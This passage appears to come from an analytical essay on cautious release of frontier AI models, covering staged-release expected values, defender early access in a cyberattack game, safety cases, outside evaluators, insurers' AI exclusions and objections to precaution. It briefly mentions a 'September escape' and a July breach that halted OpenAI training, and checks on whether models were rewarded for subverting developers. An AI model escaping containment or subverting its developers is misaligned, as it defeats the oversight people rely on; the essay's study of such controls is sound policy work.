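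The same reasoning applies to a developer that starts with a limited release and expands it if all goes well. Say that the delay costs 1 unit, so that this course pays 9 if the model is safe. If the model is unsafe, the developer finds out during the limited stage, loses 5 and withdraws it. The expected value is

9 × (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 9 − 14*p*

Immediate full release is now better only if *p* is below about 0.1%, down from 0.4%. If *p* is 0.3%, immediate full release is worth 6.97, a permanently limited release 5.97, and a limited release that the developer can expand 8.96. Being able to expand a limited release later therefore adds about 3 units.

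Bewley's rule, applied strictly, would still keep full release if that were the default, because full release remains ahead by 0.004 units at exactly 0.1%. A sensible person would probably ignore such a small difference.

The gain depends on learning whether the model is unsafe during the limited stage. If testers and early users would detect an unsafe model only half the time, the developer would expand half of the unsafe models and lose 1,000 each time. The expected value falls to 9 − 511.5*p*, and when *p* is above about 0.6%, the developer does better to keep the release limited permanently. The approach therefore works badly for harms that take a long time to appear, such as a biological attack.

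Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, just as building on the land in Arrow and Fisher's example can't be undone. But waiting can close options too. Patients may die before a delayed treatment arrives, and a company that loses its lead may not get another chance to influence its rivals. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever course leaves more of the important choices open, which is usually the slower one.

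### Early access for defenders

A limited release can reduce harm while the developer learns, but it can also give one group a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the case of an AI that is good at finding software flaws and that both attackers and defenders would want.

In their model, a developer moves first and decides how long defenders get the new AI before everyone else. The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit one or more flaws, in one-week rounds. The attacker must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can also study a published patch to work out what it repairs. A better AI raises the chance that each step succeeds in a given week.

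The researchers' own estimates show why equal access can favour the attacker. With Mythos, they give the attacker a 31% chance per week of finding a particular flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into a working attack. The average time for both steps is 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for the defender, with a week added for shipping, gives 10.2 weeks. Repeating it for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and leaving out attacks based on published patches, gives these averages:

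| Who has which model | Attack ready after | Patch ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A better model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker has fewer steps and pulls further ahead. Early access puts the defender ahead. When Landolt and colleagues solved the full game with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Withholding the model from everyone did worse than early access because it left both sides with the old model and the defender still behind.

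Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This supports the claim that defenders can use a head start, though it doesn't show how many attacks the patches prevented.

The figure of 168 days is much less secure because nobody has measured the weekly success rates behind it. The researchers estimated them by asking GPT-5.1, a language model, to play five security experts. All five were given the same test results and safety reports, and the researchers averaged their answers. They then varied the rates at random within the spread of those answers, 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials. But five roles played by one language model can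 share a mistake that the spread of their answers would not reveal, so the percentages show how stable the result is only if the estimates are roughly right.

The best length for the head start also depends on the assumed number of flaws and cost of delay. With one flaw instead of two, it was about 12 weeks. The researchers had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values. Their main result uses one of the values for which the best head start is neither zero nor the whole period. At that value, each week of delay costs a twentieth of the damage that one unpatched flaw does in a week. At three times that cost, a 24-week delay would be slightly worse than immediate release, although a shorter delay might still be better.

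Landolt and colleagues say that they have identified a strategy, not a precise duration, which seems fair. Their model assumes that no attacker gets hold of the early version and that no rival releases something similar in the meantime. The strategy suits cyberattacks because software can be patched. Defenders with early access to a model that helps design pathogens have no comparable way to protect everyone from them in 24 weeks.

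### Safety cases

Early access determines who gets a model first, but someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough for anyone. Engineers make this kind of decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI and proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

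The procedure's default is not to go ahead with the system unless there is an adequate argument that it is safe. Critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, a model that scores low enough needs no special argument.

OpenAI adopted part of this in September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman wrote that the company now prepares an explicit safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. He said the older frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models and that the industry needed new tools for developing them safely.

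On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any such run continues. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior people, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

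Giving each reviewer a veto makes stopping much easier than going ahead. Suppose each of three reviewers would independently object to 70% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. Together they would block about 97% of the unsafe runs and 27% of the safe ones. In practice they work for the same company and read the same document, so their errors would overlap and they would block fewer unsafe runs. Individual vetoes are still a stronger check than OpenAI's rules provide for releases, where the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

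OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The September guidelines therefore made stopping the default for training but not for release.

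The November account of the company's safety measures partly fills that gap. In it, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases. It also admits that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's own tendency to act as intended, to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolation and security. But a model in wider use has more access and less isolation, and the company relies more on alignment there. The safety case for a release must therefore rely on the kind of evidence that OpenAI trusts least. The document doesn't state how good that evidence must be, so outsiders can't tell what would make a case fail.

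A safety case can also fail to aid judgement even if everything in it is correct. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) observes that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. It is weaker evidence when people work in a hurry or AI writes the documents, because a text can be coherent without anyone having understood it. The paper proposes that decision-makers should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and should list what they do not understand.

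Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robot company and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They devised tests of understanding but haven't yet given them to a real decision-maker. Even so, the list of things not understood would be useful and take little effort, since a board could use it to see which parts of a confident document it is taking on trust.

Outside checks could make it harder for a developer to accept its own weak safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI describes its new outside assessments as a complement to its safety cases. Apollo Research is to place six people at the company for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or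 Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

The assessors have limited access to OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. For now, the assessors can test particular claims in a safety case but would find it harder to discover what it leaves out.

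### How insurers treat risks they can't price

Insurers lack the same probabilities, and many have chosen the opposite default from AI developers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, offered insurers optional clauses from January 2026 that remove generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

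Insurers mainly worry that many claims could arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all 10,000 customers use the same AI model and a single fault affects everyone, it has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion at once. The average loss is $100 million in both cases, but an ordinary insurer can cover only the independent losses.

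Some insurers charge more instead of refusing cover. In surveys from the early 1990s, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and their colleagues found that underwriters and actuaries asked for higher premiums when they were unsure of the probability, even if the best estimate was the same. An insurer that bases its premium on the highest probability in the range roughly follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In the three-option example, it would charge 200 units to cover the loss from full release, and nobody would buy that cover because the gain is only 10. Cover for a limited release would cost 1 unit, leaving 5 of the 6 units gained.

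Insurers cover AI where they can measure failure. In 2025 the company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. A chatbot whose answers fell from 95% correct to 85% might qualify. This kind of failure is close to Knight's insurable risk and very different from a catastrophe.

The comparison with developers has limits. An insurer that refuses a customer loses one premium, whereas a developer that withholds a model gives up a product it spent months building. An insurer also has to pay the claims, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the developer. These incentives alone could explain why insurers refuse cover and developers release their models. An insurer may also decline a very unlikely loss because it would exceed the insurer's capital, so a refusal isn't evidence that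 a disaster is likely. And an exclusion moves the cost to customers and victims without making anyone safer.

### Objections to precaution

People can overlook the harm done by delay because they don't see the benefits they missed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 American law requiring drug makers to prove that medicines worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but few would deny that people can die when a drug is approved too slowly, as well as when one is approved too hastily.

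Suppose that an AI model would save 1,000 lives a year by helping doctors. A six-week delay would then lead to about 115 deaths. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and the delay would halve its probability, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if that probability was above about 1 in 4,300. One of the two analysts described at the start would support the delay and the other would oppose it. The objection is correct that caution can do harm, but counting that harm does not remove the uncertainty. A release limited to hospitals could provide much of the benefit.

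A halt can also disrupt safety work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, and that many computing jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to secured systems. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment research, so the halt had presumably interrupted some of that work. IT之家 reports that after the September escape, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

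A long delay might also make the eventual release more of a shock. OpenAI argued for successive releases partly to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. If a developer holds back three generations and then releases the fourth, the public has to adapt to four steps at once. This is a good argument against total secrecy and for letting some outsiders study and use each generation, but it doesn't require releasing every generation to everyone.

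Rivals are a harder problem, which the two-developer game described earlier only partly captures. If another company will certainly release an equally dangerous model, withholding no longer guarantees a payoff of 0. Suppose the rival's release causes 990 of the 1,000 units of loss whatever the developer does. The three payoffs for an unsafe model then become −1,000, −995 and −990. Full release now has the highest expected value at every probability from 0.1% to 20%, so a developer following Bewley's rule would choose full release whatever the default was.

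That result holds only if the rival is almost certain to release its model. If the chance is only 50%, the probability at which the developer should switch from full to limited release rises from 0.4% to about 0.8%. The range of reasonable estimates still extends far above that. A developer that says "they will do it anyway" is making a forecast and should support it with evidence, like any other claim in a safety case. Even if the rival is certain to follow in six months, giving the model only to defenders now may be more useful than giving it to everyone.

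The last objection is that a withheld model is still dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable, and the July breach is an example of this risk. The payoff of withholding should not be set to 0 if the developer's own staff and agents keep using the model.

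But a developer that releases a model also continues to use it internally. If internal use of an unsafe model causes 50 units of harm, it does so under all three options, and in the example each rule still selects the same option. Internal danger supports release only if release reduces that danger, for instance because outside users find faults that staff have missed. Otherwise, it is a reason to add a fourth option, to stop running the model or not train it, and to ask for the safety case before training begins.
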